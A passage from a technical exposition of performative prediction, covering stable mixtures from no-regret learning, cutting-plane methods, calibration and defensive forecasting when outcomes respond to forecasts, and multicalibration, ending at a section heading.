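Even when people do react to the draw, the guarantee holds on average over draws. It gives the deployer a reason not to retrain, but any single forecast may be poor. In the cutoff example, the mix of 50% and 50.1% is almost perfectly stable. Yet the event always happens after a forecast of 50% and never after a forecast of 50.1%, so every forecast is off by about 50 percentage points. The errors have opposite signs and cancel on average. A reader who knew how the outcome responded to the forecast could predict the outcome perfectly from the announced number.

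The stability gap does not reflect this because the critic has to name one alternative for all draws. A critic who could choose 1 after a forecast of 50% and 0 after a forecast of 50.1% would have no loss. Ruling out such corrections requires calibration, which is assessed separately for each announced number.

The individual errors are smaller when the jump is smaller. In the earlier example, a student graduates with probability 78% under a red label and 73% under a yellow one, and the cutoff is 75.5%. An even mix of two scores, one just below the cutoff and one just above it, is nearly stable because the average graduation rate is 75.5%. Each student's score is still wrong by 2.5 points, as it would be without randomizing. But a lottery now decides which label the student gets, so two identical students can have almost the same score and graduation chances that are five points apart.

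## Finding a stable mixture and how many models it takes

The minimax argument shows that nearly stable mixtures exist, but a lender needs a list of models and a probability for each. Farina and Perdomo found that the lender can construct such a mixture by running any no-regret algorithm, deploying each model it outputs, and afterwards drawing at random from those models with equal probabilities. This method works for any distribution map, including one with jumps.

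### From low regret to stability

A no-regret algorithm plays a repeated game against an opponent. In round t, the algorithm picks a model θₜ, then the opponent sees θₜ and picks a loss function. The algorithm's regret after T rounds is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single fixed model on the same loss functions. "No regret" means that regret divided by T approaches zero as T grows, whatever the opponent does.

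In performative prediction, the public plays the role of the opponent. The lender deploys θₜ, a data point zₜ arrives from D(θₜ), and the loss on zₜ is the loss function for that round. Most statistical guarantees fail when the data depend on the lender's own choice. Regret guarantees still hold because they already allow for an opponent who sees the model first, and such an opponent could produce any response the public could.

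In the cutoff example, a forecaster who may announce only 0 or 1 can't do well against such an opponent. Every forecast is wrong and has a loss of 1, while either always announcing 0 or always announcing 1 would have been right at least half the time, so the average regret never falls below 1/2. A forecaster who may also announce numbers in between can avoid this, because squared error is convex and a forecast near 1/2 is never very wrong.

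To prove the result, take any fixed alternative θ′. Against the uniform mixture, θ′ saves the average over all rounds of

E[ℓ(z; θₜ) − ℓ(z; θ′)], with z drawn from D(θₜ).

The lender never observes this expected saving, only the saving on the one data point zₜ. So split the expected saving into the observed saving and the difference between the two. The observed savings add up to at most the regret. The differences behave like winnings from a series of fair bets. Once the past has determined θₜ, the data point zₜ is a fresh draw from D(θₜ), so the difference has mean zero given everything that came before. (Probabilists call this a martingale difference sequence.) The sum of the differences therefore also has mean zero, even though each draw affects which models come later. That leaves a gap of at most

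Regret / T.

This bound applies to an alternative chosen in advance and holds on average over the randomness in the data, so the mixture from a single run may have a larger gap. Farina and Perdomo also prove a bound that holds with high probability for a single run, but it includes a term that shrinks only as 1/√T. They leave open whether a better bound is possible.

### Retraining on all past data

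For strongly convex losses, one no-regret algorithm is very close to ordinary retraining: fit each new model to all the data so far, instead of only the latest round. In the cutoff example, the best fit is then the share of 1s observed so far. Starting from a forecast of 0, the first eight rounds are:

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 3/5 | 1/2 | 4/7 |
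| Outcome | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

From round 3 on, the forecast is 1/2 in odd rounds and 1/2 + 1/(2(t − 1)) in even rounds. (Farina and Perdomo's printed formula puts the forecasts at or below 1/2, which doesn't match their convention that a forecast of exactly 1/2 produces a 1.) The uniform mixture over these forecasts has a gap of 0.24 after 8 rounds, 0.025 after 100 and 0.003 after 1,000, while fitting only the latest data leaves the gap at 3/4 no matter how many rounds are run.

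Pooling works here because each new outcome moves the forecast less than the one before. Gradient descent with shrinking steps has the same effect. With steps of 1/(γt), it produces exactly the forecasts in the table, because each step moves the forecast by 1/t of its error, which is the update rule for a running average.

The guarantee doesn't cover the last model alone. A forecaster who stops after 1,000 rounds and keeps the final forecast, just above 1/2, sees the outcome 0 every time and has a gap of about 1/4. Farina and Perdomo offer their theorem to explain why common training methods don't cause runaway feedback, but the explanation covers only deployers who pool old data or take suitably small steps, and who then keep randomizing over the models they have used.

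### How fast the gap shrinks

The rate depends on the loss. Let M be the loss's largest slope in θ, W the greatest distance between two allowed models, and d the number of parameters.

| Loss | Algorithm | Bound on the gap after T rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Convex | Gradient descent with steps W/(M√t) | 1.5MW/√T |
| γ-strongly convex | Retraining on all past data, or gradient descent with steps 1/(γt) | M²(1 + ln T)/(2γT) |
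| α-exp-concave | Online Newton step, which also uses the loss's curvature | 2(1/α + MW) · d · ln T/T |

A loss ℓ is α-exp-concave if e^(−αℓ) is concave. Roughly, the loss has to curve upward only in directions in which it also slopes. This condition is weaker than strong convexity, and it covers squared error and log loss (the loss used in logistic regression) for models with several features. These losses aren't strongly convex on a single data point because they are flat in some directions. If an applicant has no real estate loans, for example, changing the weight that the lender's model gives such loans doesn't change the loss for that applicant.

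None of the bounds involves the sensitivity L. Smoothness of the loss speeds up training on fixed data, but the textbook *Introduction to Online Convex Optimization* (2019) notes that it does not improve the rate at which regret shrinks.

The constants can matter more than the rates. If every constant equals 1 and the lender wants a gap of 0.01, gradient descent needs 22,500 models when the loss is convex and 342 when it is strongly convex. Online Newton step needs about 3,200 if the model has one parameter but about 43,000 if it has ten, which is more than the 22,500 for gradient descent even though online Newton step has the better rate.

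For squared error with errors of at most 1, the factor 1/α is 2. For log loss it can be much larger, and *Exploiting Smoothness in Statistical Learning, Sequential Prediction, and Stochastic Optimization* (2014) describes an exponential factor in that case. If a model can give probabilities as extreme as 99.995%, a direct calculation gives a 1/α of about 20,000.

### Several lenders at once

The proof barely changes when several lenders share a pool of applicants and each lender's data depend on everyone's models. *Multiplayer Performative Prediction* (Narang, Faulkner and colleagues, 2022) showed that simultaneous retraining converges if the squares of the lenders' feedback strengths add up to less than 1, which gets harder to meet as the number of lenders grows. Farina and Perdomo don't need this condition. If every lender runs a no-regret algorithm on its own data, each lender's gap is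 at most the largest regret of any lender, divided by T.

The stable mixture is now a joint lottery, which draws one past round and has every lender deploy its model from that round. If each lender draws its own round separately, the result may not be stable. Suppose two forecasters predict the same event, which happens if the average of their forecasts is at most 1/2. If both start from 0 and retrain on all past data, they both produce the forecasts in the table above, and a joint draw is nearly stable. If each draws separately from its own list, the event happens only when both draw 1/2, which is about a quarter of the time. A fixed forecast of 1/4 would then do better by about 1/16.

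Narang and colleagues also study Nash equilibria, in which each lender takes into account how its own model changes the data. They consider these equilibria more informative, but they can find them efficiently only under extra conditions, and low regret doesn't always lead to one.

### When the public remembers

Listeners on a music platform react to years of recommendations, not only this week's. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (2020), by Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, models this by making each round's data a blend of the previous round's data and the response to the current model. Farina and Perdomo let the data depend on past models in any way, and the martingale argument still works because each data point is a fresh draw given the past.

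The conclusion is much weaker, though, because it only rules out a fixed model that would have done noticeably better on the data that actually arrived. Suppose an event never happens if the first forecast is 0, and is otherwise decided by a fair coin toss each day. A forecaster who starts with 1/2 and retrains on all past data ends up with almost no regret and an average loss of about 1/4. Forecasting 0 every day would have had no loss. Regret doesn't capture this mistake because it is measured on the coin tosses that actually occurred, where a constant forecast of 0 has an average loss of about 1/2.

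*Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) argues that ordinary regret loses much of its meaning when an opponent reacts to past moves. The paper proposes policy regret, which compares the algorithm with a fixed choice on the data that choice would have produced. Policy regret differs from ordinary regret much as optimality differs from stability. The paper proves that no algorithm that sees only the losses of its own choices can guarantee low policy regret against an opponent with unlimited memory. The coin example suggests why, since a bad early choice can do permanent damage.

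Low policy regret is possible if the opponent remembers only the last m rounds. As *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) explains, once an algorithm has repeated a choice for m rounds, the opponent responds as if the algorithm had always made that choice. An algorithm can therefore hold each choice for a batch of rounds and learn from the batches. This slows learning. Under the 2012 paper's conversion, regret that grew as T^(1/2) becomes policy regret that grows as T^(2/3).

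For drifting data, Lee and Zrnic prove a stronger guarantee, measured against each round's stable model, but it assumes a strongly convex loss, a Lipschitz response and a public without memory.

### Cutting down the deployments

A platform that deploys three dozen models a year would need more than 600 years to deploy 22,500. In a follow-up paper, Farina and Perdomo reduce the number of deployments to about d · log(1/ε) for a gap of ε, again for any distribution map and any convex loss. Their cutting-plane method keeps track of the alternatives that might still beat every model deployed so far:

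1. Start with a box that contains all allowed models, and pick a point near its middle.
2. If the point isn't an allowed model, cut off a part of the box that contains no allowed models, and pick again. This takes no deployment.
3. Otherwise deploy the model, collect a batch of data, and compute the average gradient of the loss at that model.
4. Discard the uphill side. Because the loss is convex, an alternative can beat the deployed model on these data only if it lies on the downhill side.
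5. Repeat until the remaining region is too small to contain a ball of a certain tiny radius. By then, no alternative can beat all of the deployed models by more than about ε, each on its own data.
6. Compute weights for the deployed models that make the mixture's gap as small as possible. This step uses only the recorded gradients.

Step 6 uses the minimax theorem again. For every alternative, some deployed model does almost as well, so a single set of weights does almost as well against all alternatives at once.

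With a single parameter, the method amounts to bisection. In the cutoff example, a forecast of 1/2 produces a 1, so any better alternative is higher, while a forecast of 3/4 produces a 0, so any better alternative is lower. The next forecasts are 5/8, 9/16, 17/32 and 33/64. After these six deployments, the forecaster can announce 1/2 with probability 50.8% and 33/64 otherwise, for a gap of 0.008. Retraining on all past data takes about 280 deployments to get the gap below 0.01. Bisection closed in on a correct forecast when the response was continuous, but here it closes in on the jump, and the mixture uses one forecast from each side.

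The method is derived from the "ellipsoid against hope" algorithm, which searches for a point that is known not to exist and then builds a mixture from the record of the failed search. *Expected Variational Inequalities* (2025) adapted it to the kind of problem that step 6 solves. That version needs on the order of d² · log(1/ε) queries. Farina and Perdomo reduced this by a factor of d by using a newer way of choosing the cuts. They also showed that the method still works when the gradients are estimated from samples.

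The final mixture can use fewer models than were deployed. By a standard fact about linear programs, some best choice of weights in step 6 uses at most d + 1 of them. In the example, d = 1 and the mixture uses two forecasts.

With ten parameters, a gap of 0.01 and unit constants, d · ln(1/ε) is about 46, little more than a year's worth of deployments for the platform. But each deployment needs a large batch of data, of order 1/ε² for a convex loss and 1/ε for a strongly convex one. With the proof's constants, that is more than 20 million data points per deployment in the convex case and roughly 10,000 in the strongly convex case. These constants are probably loose, but the method still uses more data to reduce the number of deployments. For convex losses, it needs of order d/ε² data points in total, compared with 1/ε² for gradient descent.

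### Why the number can't fall much further

Farina and Perdomo show that no method can do much better when ε is at most about 1/d. Their proof takes the problem of minimizing an unknown convex function F, using only its value and slope at chosen points, and turns it into a performative one. They construct a public for which deploying θ reveals only F's value and slope at θ, and the loss of a model θ′ is 1 plus the product of that slope and θ′. The average of the models in any ε-stable mixture is then a point where F is within ε of its minimum. Finding such a point is known to take on the order of d · log(1/ε) queries, so finding a stable mixture takes at least that many deployments. The two bounds differ by at most a factor logarithmic in d.

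The lower bound doesn't cover large models with modest precision. In that case, gradient descent is a better choice than the cutting-plane method because its bound doesn't grow with the number of parameters, d. At ε = 0.01 with unit constants, gradient descent needs fewer deployments once a model has more than about 4,900 parameters.

Even so, neither method needs the exponentially many deployments that finding a single stable model can take.

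### Replacing the mixture with one model

If a lender avoids randomizing by deploying the average of the models in the mixture, the result can be unstable even when feedback is weak. Suppose that deploying θ produces the outcome 2θ/3 and the loss is half the squared error, so ρ is 2/3. The only stable model is 0, but a mixture that picks 0 a quarter of the time and 1 otherwise also has a gap of zero. The average of that mixture is 3/4, which produces the outcome 1/2, so the prediction is too high by 1/4.

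Farina and Perdomo solve this with a stricter definition of a stable mixture. Write S(θ) for the average gradient of the loss at θ on the data from D(θ). A mixture is α-EVI-stable, short for "expected variational inequality", if

E[S(θ) · (θ − θ′)] ≤ α for every alternative θ′.

This replaces the actual saving from switching to θ′ with a straight-line estimate based on the slope at the deployed model. A convex loss never falls below its straight-line estimate, so the estimate never understates the saving, and every α-EVI-stable mixture is also α-stable. However, an α-stable mixture need not be α-EVI-stable. The mixture of 0 and 1 above is perfectly stable in the ordinary sense but has an EVI gap of 1/4, because the slope at θ = 1 implies a saving from moving to a lower model, and the slope at θ = 0 is zero, so it doesn't offset that saving.

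The cutting-plane method produces EVI-stable mixtures, given batches of the size needed for convex losses. If the conditions of the 2020 retraining theorem hold apart from the limit on ρ, the average of an α-EVI-stable mixture has a gap of at most

α + (Lβ − γ)V/2,

where V is never negative and grows as the models in the mixture spread out. Strong convexity makes averaging reduce the loss, which gives the term with γ. But the average model also produces different data from the models that went into it, which gives the term with Lβ. When ρ is at most 1, the benefit covers the cost, and the average is itself α-stable.

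The cutting-plane method also helps when ρ is just below 1, because the number of deployments it needs doesn't depend on ρ. At ρ = 0.999, ordinary retraining may take about 4,600 rounds to remove 99% of the distance to the stable model. At ρ = 1, the cutting-plane method works with finite samples, whereas an earlier method by Anagnostides and colleagues needed perfect refits.

Without a limit on ρ, averaging can undo the benefit of randomizing. In the cutoff example, the average of 1/2 and 33/64 is slightly above the cutoff. Predicting this average produces a 0 every time, so the gap rises back to about 1/4.

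A deployer who knows enough about the form of the response may not need a mixture, even when feedback is strong. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) assumes that the average outcome is s + βh, where h is the prediction, β is now the strength of the feedback, and s is a "stable signal" that doesn't depend on the model. On a video platform, h could be a video's predicted watch time and s its quality, both measured relative to an average video. The platform promotes videos with high predictions, so β is positive.

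Hardt adds a penalty δh² to the squared error, which makes retraining converge whenever δ is greater than β − 1. In the earlier example with outcome 1 + 2θ, a penalty with δ = 2 gives the models 0, 1/3, 5/9, ..., which approach 1. Each step is 2/3 as long as the one before, and multiplying this ratio by 1 + δ gives β = 2. Knowing β, the deployer can solve for the stable model of the original loss, θ = −1, after two deployments.

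But the platform may prefer the penalized model. At β = 2, the stable prediction for each video is −s, so the best videos get the lowest predictions. The platform then rarely shows them, and their watch time matches the prediction exactly. The penalized predictions are only a third of the actual watch times, but they rank the videos by quality.

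## Calibrated forecasts when the outcome responds to the forecast

Every forecast in a nearly stable mixture can be far off, as in the mix of 50% and 50.1% in the cutoff example. Calibration is stricter because it applies to each announced number separately. Whether a forecaster can achieve it depends on what people know about the forecast when they react.

### Why a fixed rule fails

Suppose the forecaster uses a deterministic rule to turn the record of past forecasts and outcomes into a single number, the next forecast. Anyone who knows the rule and the record can then compute that forecast in advance. In 1985, A. P. Dawid used this predictability to construct the adversary behind the cutoff example, who always makes the outcome contradict the forecast.

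Dawid had earlier shown that a forecaster who updates a prior distribution consistently must be certain of being calibrated in the long run. That left open whether some prior would be calibrated on every possible sequence of weather. In a one-page reply, Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that none is. When the forecast is x, let it rain with probability

f(x) = x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and f(x) = 1 − x otherwise.

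This function has no fixed point. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days with a 30% forecast and on about 30% of the days with a 70% forecast. Oakes's example rules out only perfect calibration, because it rains on 49.9% of the days with a 50.1% forecast, which is close enough for most purposes. Against Dawid's adversary, every forecast is off by at least 50 percentage points.

### Hiding the draw

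Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, showed that a forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated against any adversary who must choose the outcome before learning which forecast the forecaster drew. The adversary may know the forecaster's method and the probability of each forecast. The forecaster draws from a fine grid, such as the whole percentages, and doesn't need to know how the outcomes are produced.

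*Calibration*, a later review by Foster and Vohra (2011), gives a proof that uses the minimax theorem, as did the existence proof for stable mixtures. If the adversary had to reveal its own odds first, the forecaster could calculate each day's chance of rain and round it to the nearest grid number. The theorem then implies that some randomized method does equally well when the forecaster moves first.

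*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a more explicit method. For each grid number x, the forecaster keeps a total G(x), the number of rainy days after forecast x minus the number expected if it rained at rate x. Suppose the grid consists of multiples of 10%. The forecaster has announced 40% on 50 days, of which 23 were rainy, so G(40%) = 23 − 20 = 3. It has announced 50% on 40 days, of which 14 were rainy, so G(50%) = 14 − 20 = −6.

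The aim is to keep the sum of the squares of these totals small. Write a = 1 for rain and a = 0 for a dry day. Announcing c changes G(c) by a − c, so it changes the sum of squares by

2G(c)(a − c) + (a − c)².

The last term adds at most 1 a day, which is negligible in the long run. To control the first, the forecaster draws between the two neighbours, choosing the odds so that the totals cancel on average. Here that means 40% with probability 2/3 and 50% with probability 1/3. The product G(c)(a − c) is then:

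| | After announcing 40% | After announcing 50% | Average over the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 | −6 × 0.5 = −3 | 0.2 |
| No rain | 3 × (−0.4) = −1.2 | −6 × (−0.5) = 3 | 0.2 |

The average is the same whether or not it rains, so the adversary gains nothing by choosing the weather. The average is also proportional to the distance between the two grid numbers, so a finer grid makes it smaller.

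If some total is exactly zero, the forecaster announces that number. Otherwise, a suitable pair of neighbours always exists, because G(0%) can't be negative and G(100%) can't be positive, so the sign changes somewhere in between. With a variant that uses average errors instead of totals, Foster and Hart bring the long-run calibration error down to half the grid spacing, which is half a percentage point for a grid of whole percentages.

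All of this depends on hiding the random draw from the adversary, who would otherwise make it rain after a 40% forecast and keep it dry after a 50% forecast. The average would then be 2.2 instead of 0.2, and a finer grid would hardly reduce it. In *Faster online calibration without randomization*, Gupta and Ramdas (2022) say the adversary usually sees everything except the forecaster's randomization. Recent work such as *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (2026) still makes this assumption.

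### When people see the number

When a forecaster picks its forecast at random and publishes it, people see which number was drawn. If they react to that number, the event has probability f(p) whenever the forecaster announces p, regardless of how likely that announcement was. The forecaster is therefore calibrated for each exact number only if every number it announces is a fixed point of f, meaning f(p) = p.

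Randomizing can't make an uncalibrated number calibrated, because it changes how often each number is forecast but not the outcome that follows it. The cutoff example has no fixed points, so no mixture of forecasts in that example is calibrated for each exact number.

The alternative is to use only tests that vary continuously with the forecast, as smooth calibration does. A test c gives each forecast p a weight c(p) between −1 and 1, and its running total is the sum of c(p)(y − p), where y is the outcome. The test for one exact number is discontinuous because it gives that number weight 1 and every other forecast weight 0. A continuous version gives gradually less weight to forecasts further from that number.

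### Defensive forecasting

With continuous tests, the forecaster doesn't need to randomize or hide anything. The shortest proof is in *Defensive Forecasting*, by Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, which describes testing as gambling. A gambler who doubts the forecasts bets at the odds they imply. If the forecast is p and the stake is S(p), the gambler gains S(p)(y − p), where a negative stake is a bet against the event. If the forecasts were the true probabilities, these bets would be fair, and a gambler who can't go into debt would have at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying the starting capital by 100. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the forecasts.

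Suppose that the gambler has to reveal the function S before the forecast, and that S is continuous. The forecaster can then always prevent a gain:

- If S(p) = 0 for some p, announce that p. The gambler then has no stake.
- If S is positive everywhere, announce 1. Then y − p is at most 0, so the gambler can't win by betting on the event.
- If S is negative everywhere, announce 0. Then y − p is at least 0, and the gambler can't win by betting against the event.

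S is continuous, so by the intermediate value theorem one of these cases always applies. The argument doesn't depend on the outcome, so it holds whether or not people read the forecast before they react.

To get calibration from this, take m continuous tests and let Gⱼ be the running total of test cⱼ. Use the stake

S(p) = G₁c₁(p) + G₂c₂(p) + … + Gₘcₘ(p).

A new forecast p with outcome y changes the sum of the squared totals by 2S(p)(y − p), plus at most m. The forecaster ensures that 2S(p)(y − p) is never positive, so after T forecasts the sum is at most mT, and no total exceeds √(mT). With 100 tests and a million forecasts, each total is at most 10,000, or 0.01 per forecast.

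The grid method controlled the same kind of sum, but the stake at each grid number was just G. Because G jumped from 3 at one number to −6 at the next, no number had a stake of zero, and the forecaster had to randomize between those two.

Perdomo and Recht's *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) describes defensive forecasts as the result of correcting past mistakes, not of foresight. According to *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007), the continuous version of the method goes back essentially to Levin, and others later rediscovered it.

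The guarantee is weak when the tests are weak. Suppose the only test gives weight 1 to every forecast. In the cutoff example, a forecaster who starts with 0 sees a 1. The total is now positive, so the forecaster announces 1 and sees a 0, which returns the total to zero. The forecasts keep alternating between 0 and 1, and each is completely wrong, but the average forecast matches the average outcome, which is all the 1954 existence proofs required.

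As the tests concentrate on narrower ranges, the forecasts approach 50% instead. Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts with limited precision could then detect the bias on either side of the cutoff.

### Leaky forecasts

Kakade and Foster (2008) wanted a deterministic method because a weather forecaster can't publish a forecast that has to stay hidden until the weather is settled. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, they prove that a deterministic rule can pass every Lipschitz test in the long run.

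They also show that readers can recover ordinary calibration by rounding at random. If the published forecast is 0.8606, a reader privately rounds it to 0.87 with probability 6% and to 0.86 otherwise. In the cutoff example, suppose the published forecasts alternate between 49.99% and 50.01%. A reader who rounds to whole percentages this way gets 50% on 99% of days, and the event happens on half of those days. The method still needs hidden randomness, but the reader supplies it instead of the forecaster. It works because the outcome depends on the published number and not on any one reader's rounding.

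Foster and Hart call forecasts "leaky" if people can see them before acting. Their 2018 theorem states that, for any required accuracy, some rule is smoothly calibrated against every adversary even when its forecasts leak. The rule can be deterministic, use only a fixed number of recent rounds, and pick its forecasts from a finite grid.

When the response is a fixed continuous function, a smoothly calibrated forecaster must mostly announce approximate fixed points, because nearby forecasts produce nearby outcomes and their errors can't cancel. So a general method for leaky smooth calibration also finds approximate fixed points. Bisection search is enough to find one for a single yes-or-no event, but the problem becomes hard with many possible outcomes. Hazan and Kakade (2012) prove in *(weak) Calibration is Computationally Hard* that a sufficiently fast calibration method would give efficient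 randomized algorithms for every problem in PPAD.

Foster and Hart argue in the 2021 paper that users of the forecasts lose very little when the tests are continuous. A traveller who takes an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 70% is nearly indifferent at 70%, and could just as well switch gradually between the two choices around that point. This argument assumes that users' choices do change gradually. In the cutoff example with forecasts of 49.99% and 50.01%, someone who bets on the event whenever the forecast is above 50%, and against it otherwise, loses every bet. Someone who flips a coin when the forecast is near 50% wins half of them. Wisconsin's schools acted on a colored label, so their choices changed abruptly.

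Continuous tests also need less data. Ji and Gu cite a deterministic method whose T forecasts differ from a perfectly calibrated sequence by a total of at most 2√T + 1. For a million forecasts, that is an average difference of at most about 0.2 percentage points. They also prove that no method can improve on √T by more than a constant factor. Their proof uses an adversary that raises the chance of the event whenever outcomes have so far exceeded forecasts. This penalizes a forecaster who tries to offset earlier misses with slightly biased forecasts. Fair coin tosses would not be enough for the proof, because they leave the forecaster free to make such offsets.

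When calibration is tested at each exact forecast value, the total error grows at least as fast as T^0.54389, even if the random draw stays hidden. With the best known methods, it grows only slightly more slowly than T^(2/3). *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration* (2026) cites a lower bound of about T^(2/3) for forecasts that must also be calibrated within each of several groups of people.

### A predictor for any response

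Perdomo applies these methods to predictions about individuals. Each person has features x, which the prediction can't change. The predictor, which may randomize, announces a prediction p. The outcome y lies between 0 and 1 and can depend on x and p in any way, even discontinuously. This setup fits predictions about students based on grades already on record, but not predictions about loan applicants who change their features to get a better score.

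For a collection C of tests, the predictor is ε-performatively multicalibrated if

|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C,

where E is the average over people, over the predictor's draws, and over the outcomes that the predictions produce. A test can now single out a group, for example by giving weight 1 to rural students and 0 to everyone else.

To build such a predictor, Perdomo runs an online method like defensive forecasting on n people and records the prediction rule in use for each of them. For every new person, the final predictor draws one of these n rules at random and announces its prediction. By the martingale argument used earlier for no-regret algorithms, with probability at least 1 − δ the result is ε-performatively multicalibrated with

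ε = R(n)/n + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n).

Here |C| is the number of tests, and R(n) is the online method's bound on their running totals, which is √(|C|n) for defensive forecasting. Both terms then shrink as 1/√n. For 100 tests and δ = 1%, ε is about 0.22 after 10,000 people and 0.022 after a million. The method updates its rule after each outcome, so it suits outcomes that are known quickly, such as clicks, much better than those that take years, such as graduations.

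The theorem makes no assumption about the response, but it needs an online method that can pass the tests. Perdomo's general result for defensive forecasting covers any finite collection of tests that take values between −1 and 1 and are continuous in p, even if they are discontinuous in the features. With suitable features, the tests can include linear functions, low-degree polynomials and shallow decision trees.

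Tests that jump as p changes aren't covered, and in the cutoff example no predictor can pass both of the following two. One test gives weight 1 to forecasts of at most 1/2 and weight 0 to the rest, and the other does the reverse. Every forecast is off by at least 1/2, and errors on the same side of the cutoff have the same sign, so they don't cancel within a test. The absolute values of the two results therefore sum to at least 1/2, and any predictor fails at least one test by at least 1/4.

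Perdomo also proves that multicalibration implies performative stability under squared error, if the tests include the right functions. Let h be any rival rule that predicts h(x) from the features. For each person,

(p − y)² − (h − y)² = 2(p − h)(p − y) − (p − h)².

The left side is what switching to h would have saved with the outcome held fixed. The last term on the right can only reduce that saving, so on average it is at most

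2E[p(p − y)] − 2E[h(p − y)].

These are the results of two tests, one weighted by p and the other by h(x). If the predictor passes both to within ε, no such rival lowers the squared error by more than 4ε. (Perdomo states the theorem for yes-or-no outcomes and gets 2ε by using half the squared error.) Both tests are continuous in p, so a predictor can pass them however abruptly people respond. This is another way to construct a nearly stable mixture, and its forecasts also pass any other continuous tests the deployer includes.

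### Passing every test and explaining nothing

Calibrated forecasts can be uninformative even when they don't affect the outcome. If rainy and dry days alternate, forecasting a 50% chance of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. In their 2011 review, Foster and Vohra compare this with forecasting 10% on dry days and 90% on rainy days, which is more informative but not calibrated. An evaluator can show the constant forecast's flaw by also checking it on every second day alone.

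When the forecast does affect the outcome, there may be no pattern left for an extra test to find. Perdomo's example has no features, and the probability of the event is

g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is at most 1/2, and g(p) = p − 0.01 otherwise.

The event nearly follows the forecast but always misses it by one percentage point. There is no fixed point, because g jumps down from 0.51 to 0.49 at the cutoff. The predictor announces 1/2 or 1/2 + α with equal probability, for some tiny α. The result of any test c is then

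0.005 × (c(1/2) − c(1/2 + α)).

If c is continuous, this approaches zero as α shrinks. The predictor therefore comes as close as one likes to passing every bounded continuous test, but its squared error is about as high as it can be:

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| Just above 50% | Just above 49% | 0.25 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

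The outcomes have a variance of about 0.25, and the forecast explains none of it because it hardly varies. The highest possible error is 0.2501, at forecasts of 49% and 51%, not at 50% as the paper states. Announcing 0% or 100% would have made the event almost perfectly predictable.

Stricter testing makes the predictor worse here. Since every forecast misses by exactly one point, any predictor passes every test with a tolerance of 0.01, including one that always announces 0%. If the tolerance is tightened to 0.0001, the predictor must also pass the continuous test with weight 1 − 2p at that tolerance. The result of this test is 0.01 times the average size of 1 − 2p, so a predictor that passes must announce numbers within half a point of 50% on average. The tighter standard removes a one-point error from the forecasts but raises the loss from 0.01 to 0.25.

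Someone who saw only the data would have no reason to suspect this. Perdomo notes that, for yes-or-no outcomes, passing the tests means the outcomes look as if they were drawn at random with the announced probabilities. The predictor would seem to be describing a coin toss, even though its own 50% forecast made the outcome random.

Perdomo's introduction makes the claim for all bounded tests, but the theorem covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. The difference matters here because a test with weight 1 up to the cutoff and −1 above it detects the one-point error. The broader claim is still true, because in the earlier example, where the event's probability equals the forecast, always announcing 50% passes every test, continuous or not.

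*Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) raises a related problem with prediction sets, which are lists of outcomes meant to contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. For an event with a 50% chance, the set must include both "yes" and "no", so it excludes nothing. A predictor can therefore be perfectly multicalibrated and give no useful prediction sets. The paper proves that useful sets are achievable when the sensitivity L is below 1, but the data required grows as 1/(1 − L)², about a hundredfold at L = 0.9. Once L reaches 1, no procedure can guarantee both 90% coverage and a set that excludes any outcome.

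## What a predictor rewarded for accuracy will report

Retraining is meant to find a stable model, but a predictor rewarded for accuracy can also score well by steering outcomes toward ones that are easier to predict. How much harm this does depends partly on how far an optimal model can be from a stable one.

The earlier bound on this distance, from Perdomo and colleagues, comes from weighing two effects. Suppose the two models are a distance d apart, and let L_z be the most that the loss can change per unit change in the data point. On the stable model's data, the optimal model does worse by at least γd²/2, because the loss is strongly convex and the stable model minimizes it there. The optimal model has to make up this deficit through its effect on the data. But its data are at most Ld away from the stable model's data in earth mover's distance, so the change of data can save it at most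 L_z·L·d. Therefore γd²/2 ≤ L_z·L·d, which gives

d ≤ 2·L_z·L/γ.

The performative risks of the two models then differ by at most this distance times (L_θ + L_z·L), where L_θ is the most the loss can change per unit change in the model.

### Retraining toward the worst model

When L isn't small, the bound may allow any distance at all. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, construct a problem where the only stable model is the worst one available. Deploying θ produces the data point z = Lθ, and the loss is −βθz + (γ/2)θ². Substituting for z gives the performative risk,

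PR(θ) = γ(1/2 − ρ)θ²,

where ρ = Lβ/γ is the feedback strength. The model 0 is stable, and it is the only stable model unless ρ is exactly 1. If ρ is above 1/2, the risk curves downward, so 0 has the highest risk of all.

Retraining converges to this model whenever ρ is between 1/2 and 1. Take β = γ = 1 and L = 0.75, and let θ range from −1 to 1. A deployer who starts at θ = 1 has a loss of −0.25. The best fit to the current data is 0.75, with a loss of −0.281, so refitting looks like an improvement. But once the new model is deployed, its loss rises to −0.141. After the next refit is deployed, the loss is −0.079, and it keeps rising toward 0 with further retraining. The distance bound doesn't rule this out, because it allows a distance of 1.5 and the optimal models, −1 and 1, are only 1 away from the stable one.

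In another of their examples, the performative risk is convex however strong the feedback is. Suppose that an analyst's price forecast θ doesn't affect the average price, which is $10, but gives the price a standard deviation of Lθ. The stable forecast is $10, which is also the honest one. The optimal forecast is 10/(1 + L²). At L = 1 that is $5, which halves the expected squared error from 100 to 50. The analyst does better by understating the average price because a lower forecast makes the price vary less.

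### When an optimal model can be found

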